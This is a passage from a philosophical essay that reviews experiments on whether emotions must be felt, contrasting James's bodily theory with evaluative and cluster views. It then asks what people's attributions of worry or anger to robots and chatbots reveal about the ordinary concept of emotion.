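James lists only a few symptoms for each emotion. For sadness he mentions only crying, sobbing, a suffocating heart and a pang in the breastbone, so a participant could leave all of these out and still imagine heavy limbs. In the second study, Díaz had people recall a situation that had made them extremely afraid, angry or sad, which usually brings some of the emotion back, and then asked them to imagine feeling no changes in their bodies at all. Their average rating for the emotion fell from 4.05 to 3.45 on a scale from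 0 to 6, and 93.5% of the ratings after the subtraction were above zero. That percentage includes ratings as low as 1, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. But James's theory predicts ratings of zero, and the average was far above that.

Someone who imagines having no bodily feelings can still imagine a sense of dread, however, and the participants who called emotions mental may have meant that we feel them in the mind. Some answers in the second study fit this reading. Before the subtraction, 11 people reported the emotion but no bodily changes. They had been asked how much they were "currently feeling" fear, anger or sadness, so they were describing an emotion that they felt, though not in their bodies.

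Díaz's results are therefore good evidence that most people don't share James's concept of emotion. They don't show that people accept emotions without any feeling, because they fit equally well with Goldie's view, on which fear is a feeling directed at a danger. To test whether people accept emotions without any feeling, researchers would have to ask participants to imagine seeing the danger and feeling nothing about it, neither dread nor distress.

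Spinal cord injuries come close to a real subtraction, because they cut off much of the feeling from the body. In 1966 George Hohmann interviewed patients who said their emotions had weakened since the injury, especially if it was high on the spine. But in 2002 Pilar Cobos and colleagues found no such decrease, even in people with complete injuries at the neck. Defenders of bodily theories reply that some bodily feeling always remains, or that the brain simulates what is missing. Díaz objects that the second reply assumes people report an emotion only when they feel something in their bodies, and most participants in the subtraction studies did not limit their reports in this way. Díaz suggests that these patients may still feel emotions, but without bodily feelings.

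### Evaluation, bodily feeling and the urge to act

The subtraction studies asked people to predict what would be left of an emotion. Díaz, in *What do people think is an emotion?*, instead asked people to judge short stories in which an evaluation, a bodily feeling and an urge to act were each present or absent. In every story, someone leaves home for work and notices something in the street. Díaz didn't say what it was, only how the person reacted:

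| Emotion | Sees the situation as | Feels | Feels the urge to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | dangerous | body trembling | get away |
| Anger | offensive | muscles tensing up | confront |
| Disgust | foul | queasy | avoid contact |
| Sadness | an irrevocable loss | body drained of energy | withdraw from interaction |
| Joy | positive | body filled with energy | engage in interaction |

In the other versions, the person doesn't see the situation as good or bad, feels no changes in the body, or feels no urge to act in any particular way. Each of the three features could be present or absent, so every emotion had eight versions. Each participant read one story and rated a statement such as "You are afraid" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree").

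Díaz compared the features by how much of the variance in these ratings each one explained. Variance measures how far ratings spread out around their average. Suppose two people read a story with an evaluation and give ratings of 5 and 3, and two others read a story without one and give 3 and 1. The overall average is 3, and the squared distances from it add up to 4 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. The two pairs average 4 and 2, and measuring from each pair's own average reduces the total to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The total falls by half, so the evaluation explains 50% of the variance. The rest comes from differences between people who read the same kind of story.

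In the last two of the four experiments, Díaz combined the bodily feeling and the urge into one feature, such as feeling one's body poised to get away.

| Experiment | Participants | Evaluation | Bodily feeling | Urge to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 204 | 27% | 7% | 5% |
| Second | 339 | 15% | 7% | 7% |
| Third | 214 | 37% | 9% (combined) | |
| Fourth | 268 | 44% | 8% (combined) | |

Evaluation made the biggest difference in every experiment, including the fourth, where the story mentioned it last. These percentages show how much each feature affected the answers to these particular stories, not that people think fear is 27% evaluation and 7% trembling. Other stories could give different percentages.

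Part of the gap may come from how informative the features are. Seeing something as offensive is a fairly clear sign of anger, whereas people tense their muscles for many reasons, such as lifting a heavy bag. Díaz looked for signs of this by comparing urges. Only anger goes with the urge to confront, while the urge to get away fits both fear and disgust. If informative features count for more, the urge alone should have produced higher ratings for anger than for fear, but it produced lower ones. Each of these groups had fewer than 13 people, though, so this explanation remains possible.

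The second experiment also shows how many people attributed the emotion when features were missing:

| What the story included | Agreed that the person had the emotion |
|---|---|
| Evaluation and bodily feeling | 88% |
| Evaluation and urge | 82% |
| Bodily feeling and urge | 73% |
| Evaluation only | 63% |
| Urge only | 54% |
| Bodily feeling only | 33% |

Most people still attributed the emotion when any one of the three features was missing, so none of them seems to be necessary. Díaz concludes that emotion concepts work partly like prototypes, in which several features count towards membership but none is required. Cognitive theorists, who identify emotion with evaluation, should be troubled that 73% of people attributed an emotion to someone who didn't see the situation as good or bad.

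The people most relevant to the emotion-without-feeling claim are those who read only about an evaluation. They learned that someone saw a danger, an insult or a loss but felt no bodily changes and had no urge to act. Of these readers, 63% still agreed that the person had the emotion in question, such as fear or anger. The group was too small to establish that the true share is more than half, but a substantial number of people clearly don't require a bodily feeling. As in the subtraction studies, though, the story ruled out only bodily feelings, so a reader could still picture someone who feels frightened without trembling.

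Many participants misremembered what they had read, and Díaz removed 99 of the original 303 people from the first experiment because they failed a question about the story. Among those whose story mentioned only a bodily feeling and who attributed an emotion, 13 of 19 wrongly said that the person had also made the evaluation. The opposite mistake, adding a bodily feeling to a story that mentioned only an evaluation, was made by 6 of 22. People apparently assume that someone who trembles in the street has seen something dangerous, but not that everyone who sees a danger trembles. The difference went the same way in all four experiments, though it wasn't always statistically significant. Díaz takes this to show that people think bodily reactions depend on evaluations.

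An earlier study by Matthias Siemer (2008) supports this. As Díaz reports, participants read about people with the evaluations and behaviour typical of anger, fear or sadness. For sadness, the behaviour included crying and talking little. Participants then rated whether each person would still feel the emotion if either the evaluation or the behaviour were missing, from 1 ("definitely not true") to 5 ("definitely true"). The average rating was 1.99 without the evaluation and 3.96 without the behaviour.

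So people think that anger normally goes away once the angry person no longer sees an offence. This doesn't show that the evaluation is the anger, because an evaluation might cause an emotion that consists of something else. Siemer asked whether the person would still "feel" the emotion, so the answers show that people think emotional feelings depend on evaluations. The answers would have been the same if everyone thought that emotions were feelings.

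Philosophers often object that fear can outlast the evaluation that something is dangerous, as when someone is terrified of flying but believes that planes are safe. Díaz replies that people with a phobia of flying do report thoughts of danger. In one study, 34% were worried about crashing and 37% about being enclosed. These reports don't fully answer the objection, since someone can worry about a crash while believing that it almost certainly won't happen.

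### Being angry and feeling angry

Reuter and Díaz claim that people separate emotional feelings from the cognitive side of emotion. They base this on how people use phrases such as "is angry" and "feels angry", which some philosophers treat as interchangeable. They make the same argument about being and feeling happy or sad.

Some of the evidence comes from texts. According to Díaz, cognitive theorists prefer "being angry" to "feeling angry" more strongly than somatic theorists do. Theorists may choose the phrase that suits their theory, so this is weak evidence about anyone else. The second analysis is more useful because it covers people without a theory to defend. They favoured "being" more strongly when they specified what an emotion was about than when they specified what had caused it. For example, if a man who has skipped lunch loses his temper over a late report, his anger is about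 the report, but hunger is part of the cause. If he followed this pattern, he would tend to say that he "is angry" about the report, and be more willing to say that he "feels angry" because he hasn't eaten.

Reuter and Díaz then used vignettes in which a person either evaluates a situation in the way typical of an emotion but has no bodily feeling, or has the bodily feeling but makes no evaluation. The preference for "being" over "feeling" was again stronger when the person made an evaluation. They conclude that we should distinguish emotional attitudes, which are about something but need not be felt, from emotional feelings, which need not be about anything.

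Among the studies of humans, this one most directly supports the idea that "angry" can name an evaluation. If people use the word that way, they could call a machine angry and deny that it feels angry without contradicting themselves. But participants could find "is angry" the better description of someone who calmly judges a remark to be offensive and still think that "feels angry" is true. The pattern in the texts may also be partly grammatical habit, if "I'm angry about" is a more common opening than "I feel angry about". Arico also found that adding "feeling" made no significant difference in otherwise matched sentences, which is a further reason for caution.

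In everyday life, people seem to have some emotions without feeling them. Díaz points out in *Against emotions as feelings* that we can be angry at someone for weeks or years without feeling angry the whole time. Philosophers who think emotions must be felt often reply that this is a disposition to become angry rather than anger itself, much as a glass is fragile even when nobody has dropped it.

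Short episodes of emotion are harder to settle. In an example from Goldie, a driver swerves to avoid an oncoming car and only afterwards notices the cold sweat and pounding heart. It is natural to say that the driver was afraid during the swerve. Those who think emotions must be felt can answer that the driver felt the fear but was too busy to notice it. That answer works less well for another of Díaz's examples, a novice parachutist who was surprised to feel so calm before jumping and then noticed that his knees were shaking.

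Díaz's main experimental evidence is a 2005 study by Piotr Winkielman and colleagues, who flashed happy, neutral or angry faces at 39 students too briefly for them to notice. Students shown happy faces poured and drank more of a beverage than those shown neutral ones, and students shown angry faces poured and drank less, but the groups reported no difference in how they felt. Díaz infers that the faces caused unconscious emotions. The sample is small, and the students may have had feelings too faint to report.

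These cases concern what emotions are and don't show what most people would say about them, but there is some survey evidence. Charlie Kurth and a colleague found that people think someone can be mistaken about which emotion they are feeling, and most people accept that a wounded soldier can have a pain he doesn't feel. So it would be surprising if they insisted that an angry person must feel angry the whole time they are angry.

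Someone could accept this and still deny that a being that never feels anything can be angry. A woman who has been angry with her brother for years felt the anger when they quarrelled, and she will probably feel it again when someone mentions his name. People may call her angry when she isn't feeling it only because she feels it at those other times.

### Evidence that feeling matters most

Other studies suggest that people see feeling as central to emotion. In 2000 the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp reported that people judged feeling to be the most important feature of emotion, ahead of cognitive and bodily changes. Reuter notes that the sample was not representative and the differences were fairly small. Díaz adds that people may not rely on the features they call important when they decide whether someone has an emotion. For instance, people might say that comfort is the most important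 thing about a chair, but they would still call an uncomfortable one a chair.

That is a fair reason to give more weight to the vignettes, but Panksepp's participants could choose feeling as such, whereas Díaz's stories mentioned only bodily feelings, such as trembling and tense muscles. If people think an emotion has a feeling of its own, beyond what happens in the body, then of the two, only Panksepp's question could detect that belief.

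The evidence on happiness is stronger. Philosophers disagree about whether being happy means feeling good most of the time or being satisfied with your life. Satisfaction is a kind of evaluation, so this disagreement resembles the wider dispute about emotion. When Florian Cova and a colleague asked people to define happiness, about 80% mentioned positive feelings and about 35% mentioned satisfaction.

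Reuter, Messerli and Barlassina (2022), in *Not More than a Feeling*, tested this with stories in which a person's feelings don't match their satisfaction with life. In one, a physicist called John spends four years trying to prove hypotheses about space-time. He enjoys the work and feels good almost every day, but finds no solutions and is dissatisfied with his life. In the reverse case, John is satisfied with his life but feels bad most of the time. In the second of two studies, 402 people rated whether John was happy during those years, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("absolutely"). The average was 5.14 when he felt good but was dissatisfied, and 3.23 when he was satisfied but felt bad.

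This is the opposite of what we would expect if happiness were an evaluation of one's life. But the stories conveyed John's evaluation of his life less successfully than his feelings. In the first study, 32% of people who had read that John was dissatisfied with his life later said that he was satisfied, and 29% made the reverse mistake. Only 12% were wrong about how he felt. In the second study, participants rated the dissatisfied John at 3.86 for satisfaction and the satisfied John at 4.26, so many of them evidently didn't believe the story. If readers don't believe what they read about John's evaluation, it can hardly affect how happy they judge him to be.

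The main result holds despite this problem. In Reuter and colleagues' first study, people who had answered both questions correctly still rated John above the midpoint if he felt good and below it if he was merely satisfied. Reuter and colleagues think that when people learn that someone feels good, they directly suppose that the person is satisfied. The people who misremembered Díaz's stories made a similar inference when they assumed that a trembling man had seen a danger. In both cases, readers inferred an evaluation from a feeling, even though the story had denied that evaluation.

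### Emotions that don't fit the situation

Besides looking for an evaluation or a feeling, people also consider the person's situation. Díaz and Reuter argue in *Feeling the right way* that people are more willing to attribute an emotion if it fits the situation, as fear fits danger.

In their first study, 239 people read about someone who trembles, sweats and feels distressed and nervous. In one story, Tom reacts this way to a large pitbull that is off its lead and following him, and in the matching story to a little poodle that wags its tail. A second pair included a story about someone who reacts this way to having an office cleaned. Participants rated whether the person was afraid from 1 to 7. The average was 6.68 when there was a real danger and 5.39 when there wasn't. Only 2 of 120 people did not agree that the person was afraid when the danger was real, compared with 31 of 119 when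 it wasn't.

A cognitive theorist could reply that readers may have assumed Tom thought the pitbull was dangerous but not the poodle, so only the pitbull story contained the evaluation that, on the cognitive theory, makes a state fear. Díaz and Reuter therefore repeated the study with 229 people and stated that the person thinks the situation is dangerous. The gap shrank but didn't disappear. The averages were now 6.80 when there was danger and 5.93 when there wasn't. When there was no danger, 17 of 113 people did not agree that the person was afraid, compared with 1 of 116 when there was.

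The smaller gap suggests that the cognitive theorist was partly right, and that some people in the first study based their answers on what they thought the person believed. The remaining gap came more from the office story, which averaged 5.53, than from the poodle story, which averaged 6.28. Díaz and Reuter think that a poodle can be dangerous to some people, while having one's office cleaned isn't dangerous to anyone. Or readers may have thought that someone who trembles at a cleaner must be ill or generally anxious, and so wasn't afraid of the cleaning.

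The results for happiness were similar. Participants read about Sarah, who stays at home with her baby, is in a great mood almost every day and is highly satisfied with her life. In one version her husband is supportive, and in the other he forced her to give up her job and doesn't want her to meet other people. In both, Sarah believes he acts out of love. Across this and similar stories, happiness ratings averaged 6.60 with a good partner and 5.22 with a bad one. In a follow-up with 139 people, Díaz and Reuter also asked whether Sarah's life was moral, whether it was meaningful and whether her good feelings fitted her situation. Only the answers about fit helped explain the difference in happiness ratings, though the three sets of answers were closely related and so hard to separate.

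These results complicate the choice between feeling and evaluation, because Sarah had the same feelings and satisfaction in both versions. But fit matters less than the significance tests might suggest. About 70% of participants agreed that Sarah was happy even when her husband was abusive. In an experiment that Reuter describes, 71% said the same of George, who is cheerful and deeply fulfilled but doesn't know that his wife, children and friends despise him. Most people seem to judge happiness mainly by a person's state of mind, and a minority also want the person to have something to be happy about.

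### Anger may differ from happiness

The answer may differ between emotions. In the last of Díaz's four experiments with the street stories, evaluation explained between 48% and 67% of the variance for anger, disgust and joy, but only 31% to 35% for fear and sadness. In the first experiment, the urge to act explained 29% of the variance for fear and had no significant effect on the other four emotions. Perhaps people think of fear partly as a readiness to get away. However, Díaz hadn't planned these comparisons, the groups were small, and in the second experiment the urge to act mattered for every emotion except sadness.

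Evaluation mattered a great deal for joy, while feeling mattered more for happiness, probably because the stories were about different things. In the joy stories, someone reacts to a single event, and a body filled with energy could mean almost anything unless the person sees the event as positive. The stories about John covered four years of his life. A woman can be happy that her sister got a job without having had a happy year. Being happy about the job probably depends on how she evaluates it, while having a happy year probably depends on how she felt during it.

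We can say that a man has been angry with his former employer since 2022 even if he feels the anger only when someone mentions the company. But participants were reluctant to call John happy unless he felt good most of the time. So if people attribute any emotion to a being that evaluates but doesn't feel, it is more likely to be anger at someone than lasting happiness. This is only a prediction, because the experiments on humans removed the pounding heart and tense muscles, but none included a person who recognises an insult and feels nothing.

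## What judgements about machines can show about the concept of emotion

Machines seem to offer the case that the experiments on humans lack. Many people find it easy to believe that a machine can register an insult and feel nothing at all. If they also call the machine angry, they apparently don't think that anger has to be felt. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People attribute emotions to machines.
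2. The same people deny that machines feel anything.
3. They mean both statements literally.
4. Competent use of a word shows what its concept requires.
5. Therefore the ordinary concept of emotion does not require feeling.

Someone who knows that a cat has three legs and still calls it a cat has a concept of cats that doesn't require four legs. If the same kind of argument about machines is sound, cognitive theorists of emotion can claim that common sense supports their view.

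### Whether the same people say both things

On average, people deny that a simple robot is angry about as firmly as they deny that it feels anger, and they give ChatGPT very low ratings for emotions such as fear and guilt. They are more willing to attribute emotions to an android copy of themselves, but those who leaned towards saying it would have emotions also leaned towards saying it would feel pain. So the machines that people most readily credit with emotions seem to be the ones they most readily credit with feeling. The argument requires a machine for which people answer the question about emotions differently from the question about feeling.

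The same people must also give both answers, attributing the emotion to the machine and denying that it has feelings. Suppose 40% of people call a robot angry and 60% deny that it feels anything. These could be entirely different people. If *a*% accept the emotion and *d*% deny the feeling, the share who must do both is at least *a* + *d* − 100. Here that is zero, but it would be 30% if 70% had called the robot angry. In Ladak and Caviola's research, 44% of participants said that AI could never have feelings. If that figure is typical, more than 56% of people would have to call a machine angry before the totals alone guaranteed that anyone held both views.

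Some people probably believe both that a machine can be angry and that it feels nothing. Even a minority would be enough to show that one concept of anger in use doesn't require feeling, though this would be weak evidence that it is the ordinary concept.

### Saying that a machine has a state and believing it

A robot vacuum cleaner stops at the top of the stairs, and its owner says it's scared of falling. She may believe that it is afraid, as a dog might be. She may believe only that a sensor has registered a drop, and use "scared" as shorthand for that. She may be playing a game with her son in which the vacuum cleaner is a timid pet. Or she may have no view about what goes on inside it, but find that thinking of it as scared helps her predict where it will go. She would tick the same box on a questionnaire in all four cases, but she literally means that the machine has an emotion only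 in the first.

The philosopher Edoardo Datteri uses the term "folk-ontological stances" for people's beliefs about whether a robot's mental states are real. Datteri defines attributing a state to a robot as believing that the robot has it, so saying that it does isn't enough. If that is right, the owner has attributed fear to the vacuum cleaner only in the first case. A questionnaire records what people say or tick, and researchers have to infer what they believe.

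Datteri and other researchers put the question of reality to people directly. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked 66 people in Sweden to choose the statement that best matched their view of today's robots, and then of robots in principle, including future ones.

| View of robots' thoughts and intentions | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
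| Robots have them, or can have them | 4.5% | 18.2% |
| Don't know | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| Robots lack them, or cannot have them | 71.2% | 51.5% |

Participants then considered 15 statements about thinking, such as "Thinking requires a nervous system", and answered the question about robots in principle a second time. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer. Thellman and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the answers express beliefs, which people don't choose, rather than what philosophers call acceptances. To accept a claim is to treat it as true for some purpose, as a lawyer may treat a client as innocent during a trial regardless of what she believes. The inference is weak because people may also repeat an answer to seem consistent.

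The study is small, and its wording favours denial. The statement denying robot minds was that today's robots lack "genuine" thoughts and intentions, while the opposing statement omitted "genuine". Someone who thinks robots have a simpler kind of thought could agree with both. "Thoughts" may also suggest an inner voice, although the researchers chose the word to avoid asking about feeling.

Even so, the result counts against the argument about emotion. Judging that a remark is an insult is a kind of thought, so a person who believes that today's robots have no thoughts can hardly mean it literally when they call one angry, even if they think anger is only a judgement.

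### Make-believe and sympathy

On one view, people who talk about machines in this way know what the machine is and are taking part in a pretence. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, describe conversations with artificial agents as an elaborate make-believe in which the user gives the agent a life of its own, including things it does when nobody is looking. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, discuss the same view, which compares using a chatbot with engaging with an interactive story. They find the comparison illuminating but don't think it removes the worry that users may become dependent or deluded.

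People who are pretending can seem to believe in unfelt emotions when they don't. Readers of *Winnie-the-Pooh* agree that Eeyore, the toy donkey, is sad, and they imagine him feeling sad, but they say no if asked whether a stuffed donkey feels anything. Their first answer is about the story and their second is about the toy, so the two answers don't show that their concept of sadness doesn't require feeling. A person who says that a chatbot is sorry but feels nothing may also be talking first about a character and then about a program. Researchers could check by asking whether the character the chatbot plays is sorry and whether it feels anything, and then asking the same two questions about the program.

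Emotion words can also express the speaker's own sympathy. Someone who sees a man kick a robot may say "poor thing, it's upset" while believing that the robot has no feelings, and mean little more than that the sight is upsetting. This would help explain why people see more emotion in robots built for company than in those built for work, since we may sympathise more easily with a companion.

### Tests of literal meaning

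Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave people a way to signal that they didn't mean an attribution literally. They told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. They described Jarvis as a human employee, a company or a robot that can make its own decisions, and said either that Jarvis knew about the pollution or that Jarvis didn't. Participants then rated four sentences on one screen, from 1 ("completely disagree") to 7 ("completely agree"): that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information that he would, and that he was aware that he would.

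If people credit robots with knowledge only as a manner of speaking, they should prefer the quotation marks or "had information" for the robot but not for the human. They showed no such preference (p = 0.39). Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really mean that the robot knows.

The test may not be sensitive enough to support this. Putting quotation marks around "knew" usually implies that someone didn't really know. Participants should therefore have been much less willing to say that the human employee "knew" than that he knew, but the wording made little difference for any of the three. They may not have noticed the quotation marks or taken them as a sign of figurative speech. They could also agree with all four sentences, so they never had to choose the best one. And when a story states that the robot knows something, people may agree that it knows because they have just read it.

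The outcome of the story also mattered. When the robot knew the risk, participants credited it with as much knowledge as the human if nobody fell ill, but with less if many people did (p = 0.027). Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible, so they play down what the robot knew. People treat figures of speech in roughly the same way, using them freely until it matters whether they are literally true. The effect was small, though, and the study was about knowledge, so it doesn't show whether people mean emotion words literally.

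Adam Arico and other researchers asked participants to rate sentences from 1 ("figuratively true") to 7 ("literally true"), including obvious cases such as "Einstein was an egghead" and "Carpenters build houses". Participants tended to rate sentences about what groups want or believe, such as "Some corporations want tax cuts", as literally true. But Phelan and colleagues argue that people understand such sentences as being about a group's members, which would explain the ratings, because some directors literally want tax cuts. A robot has no members, so the same scale would be more informative for "The robot is worried".

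The closest evidence about machines and emotion comes from *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2023), which combined six studies. In total, 967 people watched or interacted with the same humanoid robot, rated its mental capacities, and answered yes or no to whether it had a mind. Those who rated its emotional capacities higher were moderately more likely to say yes. Ratings of its capacities to sense and act were at most weakly linked to that answer, and ratings of its social and moral capacities didn't predict it.

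Some people who say a robot has emotions do seem to mean it, since they are also willing to say that it has a mind. But the emotional capacities in these studies included "feeling happy", so these people probably meant that the robot had feelings too. The argument needs people who literally believe that a machine has emotions and literally deny that it feels, and the existing studies haven't identified such a group.

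### What competent use can reveal

Even if researchers found people who attribute emotions but not feelings to machines, this wouldn't by itself show that their concept of emotion allows for unfelt emotions. Many competent English speakers call koalas bears, but this doesn't show that their concept of a bear includes marsupials. Most of them have a mistaken belief about koalas and would stop calling them bears once they learned the facts. Similarly, someone might call a robot angry because they hadn't thought about whether anger has to be felt. If they took it back when asked about this, their later answer would be the better guide to their concept.

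People also extend words to new things. We say that a laptop has plenty of memory, and we mean it literally. This doesn't prove that the concept of memory people had in 1850 could apply to something without a mind, because "memory" has since gained a new sense. "Worried" could gain one too if people start using it for machines every day, and surveys would then be measuring a change in the language.

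Wyrwa's complaint about experiments on consciousness applies here too. Researchers need to work out in advance how people would answer if their concept of emotion required feeling, and how they would answer if it didn't.

### Four readings of "the robot is worried"

A care robot in a nursing home detects that a patient called Ruth has not eaten her last three meals. It classes this as a danger to her, checks on her every ten minutes instead of every hour, puts off recharging and calls a nurse. The nurse tells Ruth's daughter, "The robot is worried about your mum." Everyone involved believes that the robot feels nothing. The nurse's concept of worry determines what she means and whether it could be true.

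On one reading, emotion words stand for **evaluative attitudes**. Being worried about Ruth means taking her to be at risk, in a way that matters to you. If the robot does this, the nurse's remark is literally true. She should stand by it when the daughter asks, "Really worried?", but take it back if she learns that the robot hadn't registered the missed meals and that a faulty timer was sending it to Ruth's room. If the robot turned out to feel dread as well, its state would be more unpleasant, but it would be no more worried than before.

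Perhaps emotion words have two senses, one for the attitude and one for the feeling, as Reuter and Díaz's distinction between emotional attitudes and emotional feelings suggests. If so, the nurse could reply, "In one sense, yes." She should also find "worried about Ruth" more natural than plain "worried", because naming the object brings the attitude to mind. To tell this reading apart from the previous one, researchers need a case of feeling without evaluation, such as a man who wakes at night with a sense of dread but doesn't think anything is wrong. He is worried in one sense if "worried" has two, but not worried at all if it stands only for an attitude.

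The concept could also be a **cluster**, in which evaluation, feeling, an urge to act and outward expression all count but none is required. The robot has some of these features, so the nurse might say that it's sort of worried. Each further feature should make people more willing to use the word. Díaz found a pattern like this for humans, with evaluation counting most. A cluster concept should make individual people hesitate and choose ratings near the middle of the scale, whereas if "worried" has two senses, ratings should be concentrated at both ends because different people will have different senses in mind.

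Finally, worry may **require feeling**, and the nurse may be talking loosely, as she would be if she said that the lift was sulking. In that case, we would expect her to answer "Well, not really" when the daughter presses her. We would also expect her to be just as willing to make the remark about the robot with the faulty timer, provided that it looked equally attentive.

| Question about the care robot | Evaluative attitude | Two senses | Cluster | Feeling required |
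|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it worried about Ruth? | Yes | In one sense | To some extent | Only as a figure of speech |
| And if someone asks, "Really worried?" | Still yes | Depends on the sense | Still to some extent | No |
| What if a faulty timer caused the visits? | No | No | Less so | The remark is as good as before |
| What if it also felt dread? | No more worried | Worried in both senses | More worried | Literally worried for the first time |

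The existing results fit more than one reading. Most of the people Thellman and colleagues asked believed that today's robots have no thoughts. People who believe this would presumably say that the care robot isn't really worried, whichever of the four concepts they had. The low ratings for angry robots and frightened chatbots are therefore weaker evidence for the view that emotion requires feeling than they first appear.

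The readings make different predictions only about people who believe that the machine makes the evaluation. People who rated ChatGPT highly for reasoning may have believed this, but they gave it very low ratings for emotions. Those low ratings fit the view that emotions require feeling, and also the cluster view if feeling counts for a lot. They fit the evaluative reading only if people had some other reason for them, such as thinking that nothing matters to ChatGPT.

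### Beliefs about robots or beliefs about emotions

This problem leads to a general objection, which Buckwalter and Phelan made about Jimmy, that people's answers about robots show what they believe about robots but nothing about the concepts they use. If the daughter denies that the robot is worried, we learn that she thinks it lacks something, but not what she thinks it lacks. When describing a robot's functions makes people more willing to say that it feels something, their beliefs about the robot must have changed, since their concept of a felt state presumably stays the same.

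The best reply is that researchers can separate people's beliefs about a machine from their concept of emotion. If two people agree about every ingredient of a hot dog but disagree about whether it is a sandwich, they must disagree about what counts as a sandwich. Researchers could ask each participant whether the care robot thinks Ruth is in danger, whether it wants her to recover and whether it feels anything. They would then compare only the people who gave the same three answers. Among those who said that the robot thinks she is in danger and wants her to recover but feels nothing, the share who also said that it is worried would be good evidence about their concept of worry.

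This wouldn't work perfectly. People might not mean "want" literally, just as they might not mean "worried" literally, and those who agree on three questions might disagree on a fourth, such as whether the robot is alive. But asking people what they believe about the robot should work better than telling them what to believe, since Caviola's participants didn't fully accept what they read about a digital human's feelings.

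The objection also overlooks an advantage of asking about robots, which is that many participants assume without prompting that a robot feels nothing. They find it hard to imagine a human who recognises a danger and feels nothing, and they tend to fill in what the story leaves out. Studies of humans do avoid most disputes over whether the subject can evaluate a situation, because everyone agrees that a human can.

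### From the concept to emotion itself

Even a perfect survey would show only what people think emotions are. For a long time, competent speakers called whales fish, though whales were mammals all along. A theory of emotion can likewise be true even if it contradicts common sense.

Díaz argues on other grounds that emotions need not be felt, partly by appealing to short episodes of unconscious emotion. Díaz accepts that Goldie's swerving driver may have felt fear without noticing it, and so offers a case in which nothing distracts the person. Two friends are arguing about philosophy when one makes a hurtful remark and apologises. The other calms down and enjoys the rest of the conversation, but attacks every claim unusually hard. When her friend points this out, she searches her feelings and finds nothing unpleasant, but admits that she was probably a bit angry.

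The case isn't decisive, because she might have felt angry a minute earlier and calmed down by the time she looked. Díaz's real examples have similar weaknesses. After an incident in the air, a wartime bombardier fainted whenever his plane reached a certain height. He trembled and turned pale beforehand but told psychiatrists that he wasn't afraid, though he may have had reasons not to admit fear. Psychologists have also studied "repressors", who report less anxiety than very anxious people although their bodies react in much the same way. When researchers asked repressors to focus on their feelings, they reported as much anxiety as others did, which suggests that the feeling had been there unnoticed. They also did better than others on word puzzles that anxiety might disrupt. Díaz takes this to suggest that they may not have experienced anxiety, but it could equally mean that they weren't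 anxious at all.

The other part of the argument concerns emotions that last for years, which feeling theorists often treat as mere dispositions. Díaz replies that a brief episode of fear is also a disposition, since it disposes us to have gloomy thoughts and urges to escape, but nobody denies that it is fear. Díaz cites the philosopher Gary Bartlett, who distinguishes active from inactive mental states. An inactive volcano is still a volcano, and anger that a person isn't currently feeling could likewise still be anger. This part of the argument seems stronger because it doesn't depend on whether people have overlooked a faint feeling.

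If feeling doesn't make a state an emotion, something else must. Díaz proposes that emotions are attitudes, as beliefs and desires are. On this view, someone who believes that it will rain regards this as true, someone who wants it to rain regards it as a goal, and someone who is glad or afraid that it will rain regards it as relevant to what they want or care about. What the attitude is about distinguishes one emotion from another. For example, fear concerns things that might happen and sadness things that are certain, while pride concerns oneself and admiration something else.

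One difficulty is that we often notice that something is relevant to our goals without any emotion, as when a chess player calmly sees that a pawn move helps her plan. Díaz could answer that the player merely believes the move is relevant, and that an emotion is a different attitude from a belief. But Díaz would then have to explain how the two attitudes differ. Feeling theorists will say that an emotion includes a feeling. If it doesn't, the difference presumably has to lie in how an emotion directs attention, thought and action.

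If Díaz is right, whether the care robot is worried depends on whether it has motivations of its own, such as wanting Ruth to recover, or only carries out instructions that serve the nursing home's goals. A machine with no motivations would have no emotions, however well it detected danger. But Díaz accepts that emotions are at least potentially felt, and all of the examples involve people who can feel. A philosopher could therefore agree with Díaz about those people and still hold that a machine that could never feel anything has no emotions.

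Díaz's theory doesn't depend on how people ordinarily use the word "emotion". If people do think emotions must be felt, Díaz could say that they are wrong, as people were when they thought whales were fish. Díaz would mainly lose a reply to those who appeal to common sense when they claim that long-lasting anger is only a disposition.

If feeling theorists are right, the care robot isn't worried, and anyone who literally says it is worried is mistaken. Feeling theorists can hold this whatever the surveys find. But if the surveys showed that most people accept unfelt emotions, feeling theorists could no longer cite ordinary people's agreement, as James did. They would also have to explain why that usage is mistaken. Otherwise the two sides might just be using "emotion" for different things, one for the attitude and the other for the felt state. Feeling theorists would need evidence comparable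 to the lungs and milk that biologists could point to when classing whales as mammals. They could show, for example, that felt fear affects memory and decisions in ways that an unfelt appraisal of danger never does.
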